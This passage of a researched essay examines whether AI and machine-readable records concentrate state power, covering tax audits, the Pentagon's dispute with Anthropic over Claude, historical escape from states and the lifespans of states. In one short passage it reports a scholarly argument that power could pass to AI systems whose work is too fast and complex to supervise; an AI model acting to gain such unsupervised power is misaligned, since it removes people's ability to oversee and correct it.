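Experienced officials are harder to replace. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues let Senegal's tax inspectors choose half of a year's audits and had a risk-scoring formula choose the rest. The audits chosen by the formula uncovered 47% less evasion, or 89% less in another version of the study. They were also 17 or 18 percentage points less likely to take place. The ministry could choose which firms to audit, but it still needed inspectors to do the auditing.

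The property formula had the advantage of learning from 4,916 expert valuations, whereas no one could supply the audit formula with a similar list of firms whose true evasion was known. A government can probably replace its officials' judgement most easily where it can get a sample of right answers from someone else. Both formulas were simple by current standards. A more capable model might choose audits better, but it would need the knowledge of local firms that inspectors have never written down.

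### When rulers need fewer people

Rulers also listen to people because they depend on their labour. AI could reduce that dependence even if governments read no new records.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence governments and economies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because governments and economies depend on them. A government that neglects its people's basic needs will eventually run short of workers and revenue, even if its constitution permits the neglect. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and those that refuse will fall behind.

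Taxes are the clearest example. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American economic output, a share that has been stable for more than a century. If that share fell sharply, governments would have to collect more of their revenue from other sources. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented.

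Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, and clerks can delay an order or leak it. A ruler with autonomous weapons and automated offices would need the consent of far fewer people. In the Chinese study of facial recognition, police forces that bought the software were hiring fewer people a year later.

Legibility and this loss of bargaining power are separate causes of concentrated power. A government could know no more about its citizens than it did in 1990 but lose little revenue in a general strike, because its revenue now comes from five AI companies instead of twenty million workers. Denmark is closer to the reverse case, because its tax office knows nearly everyone's wages but the state still depends on the people who earn them. A privacy law could limit what a government learns about its citizens, but it would not make the government more dependent on them.

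The historical evidence for the argument is indirect. Feinman and colleagues found that governments were more autocratic when they relied on mines, trade routes or slaves they controlled directly, and taxes on AI profits might have a similar effect. But oil revenue did not make Norway an autocracy. Norway had an established parliament long before it found oil, which fits Stasavage's view that the order of events matters.

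The economic part is still a forecast. Workers replaced by earlier machines generally moved into other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly every kind of mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

Even if the forecast is right, the power may not go to rulers. A government that depends on five companies for its revenue has to pay attention to them, much as medieval kings had to negotiate with towns. Kulveit and colleagues also consider that power could pass to AI systems themselves, because the systems' work may be too fast and complex for anyone to supervise. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) already treats some AI systems as holders of power alongside people, states and businesses, though as a way to think about AI policy rather than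 as a measured finding. If power did pass to AI systems, the fifth premise would be wrong, because no group of people would have gained it.

### Firms as rivals and contractors

When a ministry relies on software instead of its officials, it depends on whoever builds and maintains that software. In Dakar the researchers developed the system with the tax authority, but many governments buy their systems from companies.

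Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that technology companies are becoming rivals to the state. He draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that large firms can move between countries while the agencies that enforce the law are small, divided and confined by borders. Governments are also these companies' customers. When a company supplies facial recognition to the police, trade-secret law may keep the public from learning how well it works, and the police may also prefer to keep the details private.

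Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is Veitch's example of a contractor with larger ambitions. In 2021 its chief technology officer said the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch thinks it is steadily achieving this.

A contractor that understood a government's system better than the government did would be expensive to replace. It would resemble the canal managers of southern Mesopotamia. In the model of Mayshar and colleagues, the more a king loses by dismissing a governor, the better his information has to be before he can credibly threaten to do so. A government could therefore learn far more about its citizens and still lose control over its supplier.

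Veitch argues that autonomous AI is escaping the law altogether, because legal categories such as intention and responsibility don't fit it. That may become true of some systems. But the companies that sell AI are still legal persons with offices, bank accounts and government contracts, and a government can punish them through all of these.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense began using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, in 2024. In January 2026 the department asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

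Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. This objection applied only to domestic surveillance, and he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

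The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The administration also argued that the president and the department, not a technology company, should decide how the military operates. This objection is serious because American voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A company that can veto government policy also holds concentrated power, even when it uses the veto to protect people.

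When Anthropic kept its conditions, the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The government told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. In an April order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, appeals judges called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses the "impetus" for the Pentagon's decision.

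The government had relied on more than one law, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently blocked the designation before her. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim," and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. But she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

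On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a procurement law. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also found the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law.

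On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree.

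The dispute suggests that a single company is a weak check on a government. The Pentagon found it hard to replace Claude immediately, and it required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while banning contractors from working with the company. But the Pentagon could look for another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch. Anthropic's conditions would protect Americans from surveillance only as long as no other company with a comparable model accepted the work.

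The public had no part in the negotiations. The digital rights group EFF (2026) supported Anthropic in court but argued that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on private bargaining between military officials and an AI company. It wants Congress to set the limits by law, which would bind every supplier and still apply if a company changed its policy.

### Citizens, courts and journalists reading the state

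Better information need not concentrate power if people can see what their government is doing as easily as it can see what they are doing. Mayshar and colleagues cite Stasavage's earlier argument that the small city-states of premodern Europe were compact enough for people to monitor their governments more easily, which helped those governments raise taxes and loans and so defend their independence. In these cases openness strengthened the state while still limiting what its rulers could do.

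Citizens have already used software to examine officials. In 2016 a group of Brazilian programmers crowdfunded a project called Operação Serenata de Amor. They built a program, Rosie, that searched the published expense claims of members of Congress for unusual items, such as implausibly expensive meals, and posted tweets asking the politicians to explain them. Some repaid the money, though the amounts were small.

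Journalists have done similar work on China, whose government publishes far less. In 2020 BuzzFeed News noticed that a Chinese online map showed blank squares over sensitive sites in Xinjiang. Its reporters used software to sort through the locations, compared them with other companies' satellite images and identified more than 260 fortified compounds.

Courts can demand records that no journalist could obtain. Judge Lin could call the Pentagon's evidence slim because the government had to hand it over. Courts can also protect people from an official formula. Knebelmann and colleagues mention a 2020 ruling in which Spain's Supreme Court allowed individual inspections to override a formula's property values.

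Access to records is still far from equal. Language models have made it easy for everyone to read large numbers of documents, and a reporter can rent much the same model as a ministry. But the ministry can also order a bank to hand over its records, while the reporter has to request documents that officials may withhold for reasons of security or commercial secrecy. Rosie worked because Brazil's Congress published its members' expense claims. Few people could afford to fight the Pentagon in two courts, as Anthropic did.

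Knowledge also gives citizens less power than it gives officials, who can often act on it themselves, as when a tax office finds a hidden account and sends a demand. Journalists who find a hidden prison have to persuade somebody else to act. BuzzFeed's reporters could not make China close the compounds, and Chinese voters could not remove the officials responsible. Tools for monitoring the state therefore help citizens most in countries where courts and elections already limit what rulers can do.

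The hardest part may still be getting the files. In the Idaho Medicaid case, a language model could probably now find the errors in the state's spreadsheet within minutes. But until their lawyers had the spreadsheet, it would not have helped the disabled people whose benefits the state had cut.

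## How people escaped states, and which escape routes remain

Few of the disabled people whose benefits Idaho cut could realistically have moved to another state to escape the formula. Being able to leave protects people even without help from courts or journalists, because a ruler who demands too much loses them. The sixth premise is that machine-readable records remove this protection.

### What the option of leaving is worth

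Suppose a farmer produces 100 units of food a year. She could produce 80 elsewhere, but moving would use up 10, so she would end up with 70. She will therefore accept a tax of up to 30 and leave if the ruler asks for more. If moving used up 50, she would end up with only 30 by leaving, and the ruler could take up to 70.

| Her situation | What she would have after leaving | Highest tax she will accept |
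|---|---|---|
| Moving costs 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Moving costs 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Moving costs 10, but the land elsewhere yields only 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Moving costs 10, but the ruler catches half of those who leave and takes all they produce | 30 on average | 70 |

Being able to leave protects a farmer even if she stays, as long as the ruler believes she would go. A ruler who can find runaways therefore gains as much as one whose subjects are trapped by mountains. Farmers could also escape without moving, by switching to work or crops that a tax collector couldn't find, as some did with root crops.

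### Valleys that people could not leave

Carneiro (1970) built a theory of the state on similar reasoning. Villages in many parts of the world fought wars, but very few became states. In the Amazon basin, a defeated village could move and clear new forest. Mountains, desert and sea enclosed the valleys of coastal Peru, so the losers there had to stay on land the winners now controlled and pay tribute. Carneiro found the same pattern along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates and the Indus, and in the Valley of Mexico. He called theories like his own "coercive" and theories based on cooperation "voluntaristic", and he kept this distinction some forty years later in *The Circumscription Theory*.

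David Schönholzer turned the idea into a model and tested it in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on State Capacity and Local Public Goods* (2018). Two groups fight over good land, and the winner either drives the loser out or demands tribute. The loser stays only if paying tribute leaves them with at least as much as fleeing would. The winner demands tribute only if it covers the cost of collection. If collection cost 50 units in the farmer's example, a ruler who could take at most 30 would rather drive her off, but one who could take 70 would want her to stay.

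For the test, Schönholzer divided the world's land into squares about 28 kilometres wide at the equator. He estimated how many calories each square could produce from crops available there before 1492. He measured circumscription as the difference between a square's productivity and the average of the squares within about 280 kilometres. The Nile valley scores high because it has desert on both sides, while the American Midwest scores low because the neighbouring land is just as productive.

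Only 60 squares contained an archaeological site from one of the early states. A square that was one standard deviation more circumscribed was 45% more likely to contain such a site, after accounting for its own productivity. This estimate more than doubled when Schönholzer controlled for ecological diversity, which a rival theory links to trade.

The measure still leaves most of the pattern unexplained. Cuba and Sicily score high but produced none of the first states, while the Maya built theirs in a much less circumscribed region. Schönholzer also used rivers that cross deserts as an instrument, because they create sharp differences in land quality that no ruler could have caused. The resulting estimate was about a hundred times larger than the one from the simple comparison. He suggests that errors in the land data made the simple estimate too small, but such errors could hardly explain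 so large a gap. Desert rivers probably helped states in other ways too, for example by carrying boats.

Schönholzer later extended the work with Pieter François. *The Origins of States* reports that, among stateless societies, 76% of those in circumscribed regions, which were hard to leave, had public goods such as irrigation or food stores, compared with 20% of the others. On the Kachi Plain, in present-day Pakistan, trade, irrigation, organised conflict and inequality followed soon after farming. In the wetter middle Ganges, where people could easily move on, these took another 3,000 years. But hereditary rank was about equally common whether or not people could leave. If poor escape routes mainly helped people to dominate their neighbours, hereditary rank should have been more common where leaving was hard.

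People who can't leave also have more reason to dig a canal together. In *Historical Government*, Heldring (2025) writes that Schönholzer and François think circumscription made cooperation more rewarding as well as flight more difficult. Heldring, who also helped study the shifting rivers of southern Iraq, reports that even cooperative states formed only where migration was not the better option. Theories based on cooperation and theories based on extraction therefore both predict states where leaving was hard, so we can't tell from a map of early states how much their rulers were able to take.

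Egypt allows a different kind of test because the value of leaving changed over time. Mayoral and Olsson predicted in *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development* (2024) that the state would be most stable when the land around the Nile valley was much less productive than the valley itself. Their data cover 2686 to 740 BCE, and they measure stability by how long rulers kept power. In an earlier version, *Pharaoh's Cage* (2019), they found that more rain in the surrounding land led to more instability after a delay, which they attribute to farmers having somewhere else to go. Wetter land could also have supported more herders, who might have raided the valley. The rain also brought an immediate increase in pyramid building, which is surprising if rulers had to demand less from farmers who could leave.

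Some archaeologists reject Carneiro's account. It requires valleys so crowded that people fought over land, but researchers found no overpopulation in the Nile, Tigris and Euphrates valleys. Stocker and Xi’ao (2019), in *Early State Formation*, dismiss the theory completely and argue that the earliest states formed near river mouths, where wild food from the water was abundant. Their explanation does not fit the Zapotec state, whose capital was in an inland valley.

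### An abandoned institution in Iraq

People seem to have walked away from an early centralised institution at Shakhi Kora, on the Sirwan river in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. *There and back again* (Glatz, Del Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes the excavation of four successive large buildings there from the fourth millennium BCE. They contained large numbers of crude bowls, many of which had held meat stews. The excavators think the institution paid workers with this food.

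The early buildings were local in style, but the last was a pillared hall with clay drains and pottery typical of Uruk, far to the south. People left it some time after about 3600 to 3400 BCE, with no signs of an attack or a fire. They did not clear it out, and the walls eventually crumbled over storage jars still standing in a row.

A survey of about 4,000 square kilometres around the site found that the number of settlements then rose from 26 to 32, but the new ones were small, and people abandoned about half of the old ones. Nobody in the area seems to have tried centralised institutions again for almost 1,500 years. Glatz and colleagues conclude that people were "voting with their feet". The animals eaten at the site had grazed nearby, so the institution may have controlled only a small area. If so, a family could have escaped it by moving a short distance.

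There are other possible explanations. The excavators rule out the severe drought of about 3200 BCE because the hall seems to have been empty by then, although their dates have a wide margin of error. Farming there also depends on rain that varies greatly from year to year, so a few bad harvests could have driven people away without any change in the global climate. Or the institution might have failed first, perhaps because it lost its connections with Uruk, and people left because it no longer fed them. The excavators have uncovered less than 1% of the site, and with no written records, there is no direct evidence of what anyone who left thought of the institution.

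Later peoples did dismantle authority deliberately. Heldring cites the anthropologist Robert Lowie's account of the Plains Indians, who gathered in large camps for the communal buffalo hunt. They appointed police who could whip offenders and destroy their property, but the police lost their power when the camp broke up after the hunt. This example makes the excavators' explanation more believable, but it isn't evidence about Shakhi Kora.

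### The hills of Southeast Asia

The best-known history of escape is Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). It covers about 2.5 million square kilometres of uplands, from Vietnam's Central Highlands to north-eastern India, including much of south-western China. Scott calls this region "Zomia", from words for "remote people" in local languages. Michaud's *Zomia and beyond* discusses the name alongside others, such as the "Southeast Asian Massif".

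Valley kingdoms depended on irrigated rice, which needed many workers close to the capital. Land was plentiful and people were scarce, so kings fought wars largely to capture people. Scott argues that for about two thousand years, many people facing taxes, forced labour, conscription or slavery fled uphill. Armies could cross plains quickly but struggled on steep paths, especially in the rainy season.

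Scott interprets much of hill life as a way of staying out of reach of states. Hill farmers moved their fields every few years and grew root crops, which an army could not easily seize. They lived in small groups that could split up, and often had no permanent chief through whom a king could rule. Many could change their language and ethnic identity when it suited them, which made them hard to register. Scott also suggests, more tentatively, that some peoples gave up writing. Several have legends about a script they lost. A spoken family history is easier to change than a written one when a group needs new allies or wants to deny an old obligation.

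The historian Victor Lieberman examined these claims in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia* (2010). According to *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a blog post about his review, he accepts that the hill peoples shaped their societies partly in response to the kingdoms below them. But he objects that Scott used no Burmese-language documents and gave little direct evidence that large numbers of people fled to the hills. He also thinks Scott overstated the importance of manpower to the kingdoms, which depended on maritime trade as well.

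Lieberman's comparison with the interior of Borneo is particularly damaging. People there also moved their fields, lived in small groups and spoke many local languages, but they had no powerful kingdom nearby to escape. These habits could be a sensible way to live in thinly populated hills, and people who fled a king might have adopted them for that reason.

Specialists on particular hill peoples add that many of these peoples wanted relations with states. The anthropologist Hjorleifur Jonsson worked with the Mien, who kept documents in Chinese script that they said recorded an emperor's promise to exempt them from taxes and forced labour. This suggests that some hill people negotiated their freedom and valued writing because it helped them prove it. Some historians also describe hill communities as loose vassals of Tai-speaking lords in the valleys.

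Scott had already answered part of this criticism in the book, where he argued that archives favour states because courts write chronicles and build in stone, while mobile people leave few traces. Documents would be scarce if people had successfully avoided officials, but also if few people had fled, so the lack of them doesn't show which account is right.

Using a worldwide historical database, Heldring finds that communities with states nearby are less likely to be states themselves. He suggests that many knew about states and chose not to form one. However, states may also have conquered their neighbours on good land, leaving only those in places not worth conquering.

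Scott limited his argument to the period before about 1950. Since then, roads, aircraft and telephones have closed this escape route, mainly by making it easier for governments to send soldiers and officials into the hills. This happened long before software could interpret records.

### Communities of escaped slaves

The records are much better for the Maroons, people who escaped from slavery in the Americas and formed independent communities. Colonial governments wrote about fighting and negotiating with them. The anthropologist Richard Price also compared Dutch archives with the oral histories of the Saamaka, whose ancestors had escaped from plantations in Suriname.

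Escaping slavery was extremely dangerous. Owners placed newspaper notices that described runaways' scars, brands, skills and speech, and enslaved people who travelled alone usually had to carry a written pass. Captured runaways risked mutilation or death. Most enslaved people never joined Maroon communities, so these communities did little to limit what owners could take from them.

Maroons lasted longest where the land protected them. In Suriname, they lived behind rapids and dense forest, grew crops in scattered clearings and raided plantations for tools and weapons. The Dutch made peace with the Ndyuka in 1760 and the Saamaka in 1762, and both peoples still live there. Palmares, a group of Brazilian settlements with thousands of inhabitants, survived for most of the seventeenth century before Portuguese forces destroyed its main town in 1694.

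In Jamaica, the British failed to defeat the Maroons under Cudjoe and signed a treaty with them in 1739. It recognised their freedom and granted them 1,500 acres. Cudjoe promised in return to hand over any new runaways, to keep roads open to his town and to let two white men live there, which gave the British a way in and observers. Escape became harder for people who were still enslaved, because the Maroons knew the hills far better than any colonial patrol.

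After another war in 1795 and 1796, the colony deported more than 500 people from the same town to Nova Scotia. The Maroons are clearer evidence than Zomia that people a state could not reach could win concessions from it. But the concessions benefited people who had already escaped, partly by harming those who had not.

### Russia's electronic draft register

When President Putin ordered a mobilisation in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. Men could also stay and ignore the summons. *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026), from the independent news outlet Meduza, reports that the maximum penalty for not appearing was then a fine of 3,000 roubles. The authorities have since worked to close both routes.

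Russian men could once avoid a draft summons by living somewhere other than their registered address, because an official had to find them and get their signature. A law passed in April 2023 created an electronic register that draws on records from other agencies, including the tax service. RuNews24's *Цифровой капкан* (2026) reports that a summons now counts as delivered seven days after it appears in the register, even if the man never logs in to see it. Conscription has also run year-round since the start of 2026.

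The summons can bring a ban on leaving Russia. If the man still does not appear, he can lose the right to drive, take out loans or register property. These penalties also make it harder to hide at home, because they restrict things people ordinarily do under their own names.

The register came into full use in March 2026. Idite Lesom, a Russian project that helps men avoid military service, heard from 73 conscripts who tried to leave between 18 and 31 August. Fifty got out and 23 did not, according to Pressorg24's *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решениям военкоматов* (2026). For some, the ban appeared only while they were at passport control. Some had never received a summons, according to 24 Канал's *Пастка на кордоні* (2026). Seven of eleven who tried to leave through Belarus failed, which suggests that Belarusian border guards can check Russian bans.

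These figures don't show how often Russia stops conscripts in general. Men who expected trouble were probably more likely to contact the project, and men who had already learned of a ban may never have gone to the border. Still, about two-thirds of this worried group crossed, so the border was far from closed.

The project also reported the first known case of a reservist whom a draft office had barred from leaving. He was 24, had finished his compulsory service and was trying to fly out of Krasnodar. He had answered a summons in November 2025, but the register listed him as absent. He had seen no ban in it before he travelled. As in Robodebt, the person affected had to correct the state's mistake. Errors like this may also deter others, since they can't be sure that obeying the rules will let them leave.

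Evading a mobilisation summons was still not a crime in Russia in September 2026, though the maximum fine for ignoring any summons had risen tenfold. Putin called talk of another mobilisation "complete nonsense" that month. In October the Interior Ministry was considering allowing officials to refuse passports to men of draft age who had no military ID, according to Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026).

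None of this requires advanced AI. Officials need a list, border posts that can check it, and guards who will enforce it. Governments can also close borders without a list, as East Germany did in 1961 when it built the Berlin Wall after about three million people had left. But a wall stops nearly everyone, including tourists, traders and people the government would be glad to lose. A list lets a government stop only the men its army wants, so it can restrict departures for years at a much lower economic cost.

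Rulers are sometimes willing to let people leave. Many of those who left Russia in 2022 opposed the war, so their departure removed potential protesters. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave from the port of Mariel. Software could help a government decide whom to keep and whom to let go.

People who leave need another country to admit them, and those countries check records too. In October 2025 the European Union began recording the faces and fingerprints of most visitors from outside the bloc at its borders. This makes it harder to enter under a false name or to overstay a visa unnoticed. Governments can still offer asylum, and the home government can't use its own database to reach a citizen who has settled abroad, although it can use it to identify relatives who stayed behind.

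### Cash, encrypted messages and movable wealth

People who stay can try to keep their work out of the records. This is hard for those who earn wages from a large employer, and card payments create records that software can compare with a tax return. But a builder or cleaner whose customers pay in cash leaves few records for software to check. Surveys by the European Central Bank found that people in the euro area still used cash for 52% of in-person payments in 2024, down from 59% in 2022.

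People can also return to cash when electronic payments become expensive. In May 2022 Ghana introduced a 1.5% tax on most electronic transfers. Many mobile money users cut back on transfers, and the tax raised far less in its first year than the government had forecast. This form of exit has disadvantages, like the poorer land in the farmer's example. Informal workers usually have no pension or sick pay, and they struggle to borrow or to grow a business beyond people they know. These disadvantages will grow as more shops, landlords and public services refuse cash, even if no official ever looks at the payments.

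Encryption protects a different kind of exit by letting people organise without the state reading their messages. But phone networks can still track each phone's approximate location, and records of who contacts whom can reveal a group even when its messages are unreadable. Governments can also make private services hard to use. Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, and from that September it required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messenger, on new phones. People who plan to leave the country in secret still have to show a passport at the border.

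People can move their wealth abroad without leaving themselves. Governments now exchange bank data, which has closed much of this route, though not for property and some crypto-assets. Rich people can also move abroad, because many countries compete for wealthy residents. Some governments respond by taxing people who leave. Norway, for example, tightened its tax on the unrealised gains of departing residents after wealthy Norwegians moved to Switzerland. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Both governments can keep a claim on income or wealth they already know about, if they can find a way to collect.

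These escape routes help different people. Cash helps a street trader far more than a salaried nurse, and a second passport helps mainly those who can afford one. If AI closed these routes, most wage-earners in rich countries might notice little difference, but people in cash economies and political opponents could lose a lot.

### Whether leaving matters less where people can vote

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving it, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. Voting is one form of voice. Ghanaians used both exit and voice against a tax on electronic transfers. They reduced their transfers, and in December 2024 they elected an opposition that had promised to abolish the tax, which it did in 2025.

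Being able to leave easily can weaken protest at home if the people most willing to complain leave first, but it can also strengthen protest. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans escaped that way. Their departure encouraged others to demonstrate at home, and Hirschman later wrote that leaving and protesting had reinforced each other. Being able to leave may also help give people a say in the first place, since early rulers had more reason to listen to a council when people could leave.

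Voting is a poor substitute for leaving when the majority is willing to see a group harmed. The immigrants whose addresses the IRS gave to ICE could not vote, and the Dutch parents wrongly accused of fraud were too few to decide an election. A person can leave without anyone else's agreement, but needs millions of others to vote out a government. Leaving can also be quicker, which matters to a conscript who has a week to answer a summons when the next election is three years away.

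Democracies also use linked records to restrict travel. The United States can refuse or revoke the passport of someone with a large unpaid tax debt after the tax office certifies the debt to the State Department. The debtor can challenge this in court, and voters can replace the legislators who passed the law. These safeguards make the restriction much less dangerous than Russia's, although the two systems work similarly.

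Escape routes would matter most if elections stopped being fair, when people might need to leave quickly. The Dutch population registers passed from an elected government to an occupying one within days. A new ruler who inherited a link between government records and passport control could use it against opponents immediately, while they were still deciding whether to leave.

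## Whether better information makes states last longer

A government that can find its opponents and stop them from leaving ought to be hard to overthrow, so people who compare data to grain often conclude that well-informed rulers will last longer.

How long power lasts is a separate matter from how concentrated it is. Hitler had almost unlimited power, but his regime lasted only twelve years, while the Venetian republic lasted about a thousand years under doges who had far less power. Duration also depends on whether one counts the years of a ruler, a regime or a state. A dictator can die while his party stays in office, and the party can lose office while the state keeps its borders, tax offices and files.

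### Why early states broke up so often

Scott writes in *Against the Grain* that few kingdoms in early Southeast Asia outlasted two or three reigns. The Third Dynasty of Ur, which ruled southern Mesopotamia until about 2000 BCE, was unusually stable for its region, with five kings succeeding one another over about a century.

Scott attributes this fragility largely to how these states concentrated people, animals and grain on a small area of good land. Infections spread easily there. The population depended on a single annual harvest of one or two cereals, so a flood or a crop disease could ruin both farmers and rulers. Intensive farming exhausted the soil or left salt in it. Cities fought one another, and rival heirs fought over the throne. Scott thinks raids by peoples outside the state may have limited its growth more than anything else.

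Overtaxed subjects also left. Moving grain from distant districts used up much of its value, so in an emergency rulers demanded more from the farmers closest to the capital. When herding peoples called Amorites threatened Ur, its generals took so much grain that farmers resisted or fled.

Some of these problems came partly from a lack of information. Rulers could not match taxes to what people could pay, and they could not monitor collectors who kept some grain for themselves. But Scott infers from how often states collapsed that signs of trouble "either were not received or were ignored". Better records would have helped only the rulers who received no warning.

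Ur's officials left tens of thousands of clay tablets, making their state one of the best documented in the ancient world. Good records may have helped it outlast its neighbours, but it still collapsed.

### Governments that fell while their people survived

Early archaeologists dug mainly in palaces and temples. When a court disappeared, so did its monuments, luxury goods and often its writing, which could look like the end of a whole society. More recent researchers also map villages and study soils, rainfall and trade, which helps them tell whether people died, moved away or carried on farming. Scott describes many collapses as "disassembly", in which a kingdom breaks up into smaller, often more durable units.

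After Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up, provincial governors paid the court only nominal allegiance, but the population does not seem to have crashed and taxes may have fallen. The Amorites who took over from the kings of Ur seem to have abolished most taxes and forced labour. Other collapses were much worse. Scott cites an estimate that the population of the southern Levant once fell by 90 to 95 per cent.

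Skeletons suggest that many people were healthier without the western Roman Empire. By the end of the empire, its inhabitants were eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends would have predicted, according to Kemp's figures in the profile by Wismayer, and people around the Mediterranean grew taller again after it declined. However, a smaller population has more land and food per person, so taller skeletons don't show that the collapse itself was harmless.

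### Kings who claimed more control than they had

Much of the evidence about what early rulers knew comes from the rulers themselves. In *Early Mesopotamia*, Richardson (2012) calls the region's kingdoms "presumptive" states because their kings claimed powers over land and people that they did not yet have. An inscription announcing that the king had brought justice to the whole country may have been an attempt to persuade people to use his courts. Hammurabi of Babylon, for example, published a law code with nearly 300 rules, but surviving contracts and court records almost never cite it.

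Monuments can mislead historians in the same way. Scott cites Richardson's finding that a city wall at Larsa took much less labour to build than scholars had supposed. A large wall is therefore weak evidence that a king could summon a large workforce.

Richardson (2014), in *Mesopotamian Political History*, argues that rulers used ambiguity strategically, and that historians can learn from what the records leave out. If a district never appears in the tax records, it may have been exempt, or the king may never have controlled it. Moreno García and Richardson (2025), in *Monarchies and the Organization of Power*, compare royal claims with actual power in Egypt and Babylonia between 2100 and 1750 BCE, and ask whether centralisation was "more apparent than real".

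If Richardson is right, a king with a huge archive may have known a great deal about his own estates and very little about everyone else. Ur would then be a poor example of a well-informed state that fell. It would also be a mistake to test the value of information by comparing how many tablets each kingdom left with how long it lasted.

### How the risk of ending changes with age

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues statistically analysed the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. The dates came from MOROS, a database that co-author Kemp had compiled from encyclopaedias, specialist histories and older databases. The team then repeated the analysis with 291 polities from Seshat, a separate historical database.

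They use survival analysis, which estimates the risk that a state will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. The table uses two invented groups of states to show why this is more informative than an average lifespan. In one group, the risk is always 0.5% a year, while in the other it rises steadily from 0.2% at formation to 0.8% after two centuries and then stays there. In both, 37% of states reach the age of 200.

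| Age of the state | Chance of lasting another century if risk is constant | Chance if risk rises for two centuries |
|---|---|---|
| New | 61% | 70% |
| 100 years | 61% | 52% |
| 200 years | 61% | 45% |
| 300 years | 61% | 45% |

An earlier study of 42 empires had found constant risk, as in the middle column. In both databases, Scheffer and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the right column. The pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived because families run out of heirs or fight over the succession. *Why civilizations collapse* (2024) explains that the human risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. Because the risk for states levelled off, some lasted much longer than the rest.

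The start and end dates of states are often disputed. The BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), by Kemp and others, gives the example of the Byzantine Empire, which might have ended when the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, when crusaders sacked the city in 1204, or when the empire lost much of its territory in the seventh century. The researchers used both early and late estimates. An "ending" in the data can also be anything from a coup to the loss of writing and most of the population. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, says that separating these cases would make the database far more useful.

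The choice of states may also affect the result. MOROS leaves out city-states, the Maya, the Zapotecs and other polities whose status or dates were unclear. It also starts at 2000 BCE, so the study provides little evidence about the very first states. States were included only if their institutions did not rely on the ruler's charisma. This could exclude kingdoms that collapsed when their founder died, which would make young states look safer than they were.

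*The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* reports almost the opposite pattern, with states less than nine years old the least stable and average instability more than 30 times lower in states over 200 years old. It measured unrest rather than when states ended, so both results could be correct, but together they make it hard to believe that states simply weaken with age.

Even the levelling after 200 years has more than one explanation. If some states are sturdy and others fragile, the fragile ones end first, so the survivors are increasingly the sturdy ones. The average risk could then level off while each state's own risk kept rising.

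The study did not measure how much rulers knew, so it does not directly test whether better information makes states last longer. Older states had usually had more time to build registers and train officials, but states' risk of collapse rose over their first two centuries, which suggests that these advantages were not enough to protect them.

### Why extraction could make a state brittle

Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons why states might weaken, including soil damage, disease in crowded cities, the cost of complex government and the growing wealth of a small elite. Droughts and invasions still matter, but the archaeologist Kohler says they are "often" just triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics (quoted in Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

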